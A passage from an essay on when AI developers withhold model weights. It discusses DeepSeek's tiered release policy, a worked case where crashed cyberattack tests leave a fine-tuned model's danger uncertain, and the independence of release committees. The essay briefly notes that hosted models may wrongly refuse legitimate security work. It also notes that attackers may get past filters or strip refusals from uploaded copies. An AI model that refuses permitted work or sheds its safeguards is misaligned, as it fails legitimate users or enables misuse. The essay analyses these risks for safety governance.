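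A decision not to release a model also needs a review date, or it may last far longer than anyone intended, as the moratorium on H5N1 research did. Reports of DeepSeek's policy include no timetable for reconsidering a refusal, although the company plans to reassess models at major updates.

Under DeepSeek's tiers, some refusals to release a model may expire on their own. An L3 model becomes L2 when the leading hosted models overtake it, and L1 when someone publishes a stronger open model, even though the model itself is no safer. Commey's list of triggers is a better guide because it can include changes that reduce the danger, such as software makers installing patches, and evidence that withholding is hurting defenders. A sensible procedure would schedule a review, perhaps three months away, and hold it earlier if one of these triggers occurred.

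### A case with ten days to go

Suppose a company has promised to publish a model's weights in ten days. Customers can already use the model through the company's website. It is better at hacking than any open-weight model but worse than the leading hosted ones, so it would be L2 under DeepSeek's policy.

Before testing, the company decided it would not publish the weights if a maliciously fine-tuned version completed three or more of ten simulated attacks. That version completed two and failed five, and the testing software crashed during the other three, so the score could be anywhere from two to five. Repairing the software and repeating those three runs will take 17 days, a week longer than the company has. A rival has published the weights of a weaker model, which completed one attack.

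The head of testing can delay the release, and the company needs its committee's approval to go ahead. The people who want to publish must show that the score is within the threshold of three, so a score that might be five is not enough. The threshold stays the same even if someone argues on the ninth day that a fourth attack was unrealistic. On the tenth day the company keeps the weights private, announces that one security test is incomplete, and promises a decision a week later. It can still give vetted defenders wider access to the hosted model, or publish a smaller model that has passed its own tests.

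If the final score is two, the company checks the model against the latest open models and publishes. If the score is three or more, the committee refuses and sets a review date.

This also appears to be the better choice under the payoffs from the earlier example (+100 for publishing a safe model, −400 for publishing a dangerous one and 0 for never publishing). Suppose the crashes leave the reviewers with a 30% probability that the model is dangerous. The repeated runs would catch 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones, and the extra week would reduce the value of a safe release by 1.

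Publish on the announced date: 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −50

Finish the test first: 0.7 × 0.9 × 99 − 0.3 × 0.3 × 400 ≈ 26

These numbers are invented, so it is more useful to know how much each would have to change to alter the decision. The table varies one fact at a time.

| Changed fact | Best choice |
|---|---|
| The probability of danger is below about 4% | Publish on the announced date |
| The probability of danger is above about 43% | Withhold |
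| The repeated runs would catch fewer than about 48% of dangerous models | Withhold until there is a better test |
| The extra week would remove more than about 43 of the 100 | Withhold |
| The rival's model already makes more than about 91% of the harm possible, and publishing is still just as useful | Publish on the announced date |

Time pressure does not strengthen the case for publishing here, because publishing on the announced date is worth −50 however fast the model loses value. If it loses value fast enough, the test may not be worth finishing, but the company should then keep the weights private.

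The company's own calculation may be quite different. If it expected to bear only a tenth of the harm, publishing on time would seem worth 58 and finishing the test about 59. If it expected to lose slightly more than 2 of the 100 in that week, instead of 1, it would publish on time. That is a good reason to give the power to delay release to someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch.

The rival's model is weaker, so it does not move the company's model out of L2. It may already make some of the harm possible, but it also provides some of the benefit. If it reduced the added harm, the added benefit and the loss from delay by the same proportion, finishing the test would still be the best choice.

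If a rival's model had instead completed six attacks, the company's model would be L1 on this test, because it could not have scored more than five. DeepSeek's policy would then no longer require committee approval, but the company's own limit of three attacks would still apply. Before setting that limit aside, the committee should ask whether the people it worries about can run the rival's model, which might need far more expensive hardware.

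The cause of the crashes also matters. If the company's testing software failed for reasons unrelated to the model, the three runs provide no evidence either way. If the model caused the crashes by misusing its tools, an amateur might get stuck at the same point, but a skilled group could repair the tools and continue. With a profile of the attacker, as Zhang proposes, the reviewers would know which of these attackers the threshold was meant to cover.

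A short version of Commey's memorandum for this case might look like this:

| Group | Access if the company withholds the weights | Access if it publishes | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised criminals | The rival's weaker model, and hosted models if they can get past the filters | Immediate | Tests of both models after fine-tuning |
| Small security teams | Hosted models, which may refuse legitimate work | Immediate, if they have the hardware | Records of wrongly blocked requests |
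| Casual misusers | The rival's weaker model | Soon, once someone uploads an uncensored copy | How easily testers can remove the refusals |

The company would reopen the decision when it finished the repeated runs, when someone published a stronger open model, or when software makers fixed the weaknesses that the model had exploited. It would also do so if security teams showed that hosted models were blocking urgent work. These triggers are useful only while the weights are private.

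### Can a company judge its own release?

Employees on a release committee decide on a product that funds their own salaries. Liu doubts that companies will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests, and DeepSeek's committee includes managers who must consider both. A company can also rewrite its policy or remove it from its website without anyone else's approval.

Employees know the model best and can act faster than an outside body, and internal review can stop a product, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But DeepSeek could make its committee more independent by giving two or three outside experts a vote. It is currently allowed, but not required, to invite them.

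A related problem is that the records may stay private. DeepSeek requires a documented safety margin for L3 weights but has not committed to publishing the full analysis, and 程 adds that it is unclear how the company will quantify the margin. Outsiders may therefore learn that a margin exists, but not how large it is or whether it is based on one optimistic expert's judgment. ChinaTechNews suggests that organisations subject to the EU's AI Act may still have to do their own tests before using the weights in high-risk work.

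Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model nearly crossed a red line could help someone get it to cross. A developer could publish its committee's votes and reasons without the dangerous details, as the biosecurity board did over H5N1. It could then give the full record to an outside auditor or a government institute.

Strict procedures may favour large firms. A worst-case fine-tuning study needs expensive computing and specialists that few small developers have, and a seven-person committee could take up most of a start-up's staff. DeepSeek's first tier reduces this burden, since a small developer whose model is well behind the best open ones would need only an ordinary assessment. A small team with an unusually capable model would still struggle. Shared tests or publicly funded evaluators would be a better remedy than an exemption, because the team's model could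 do as much harm as a large company's.

Procedures may also give an advantage to less careful publishers, who can take users while a careful developer is still testing. Under DeepSeek's tiers, a careless release can lower the requirements for later models. Fixed limits on harm would prevent that, but developers would sometimes have to withhold a model when people can already download a more harmful one.

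If the procedure works as DeepSeek intends, the company's most capable models might be available only through its API. People who need to keep data on their own machines would then have to rely on older or less capable models.
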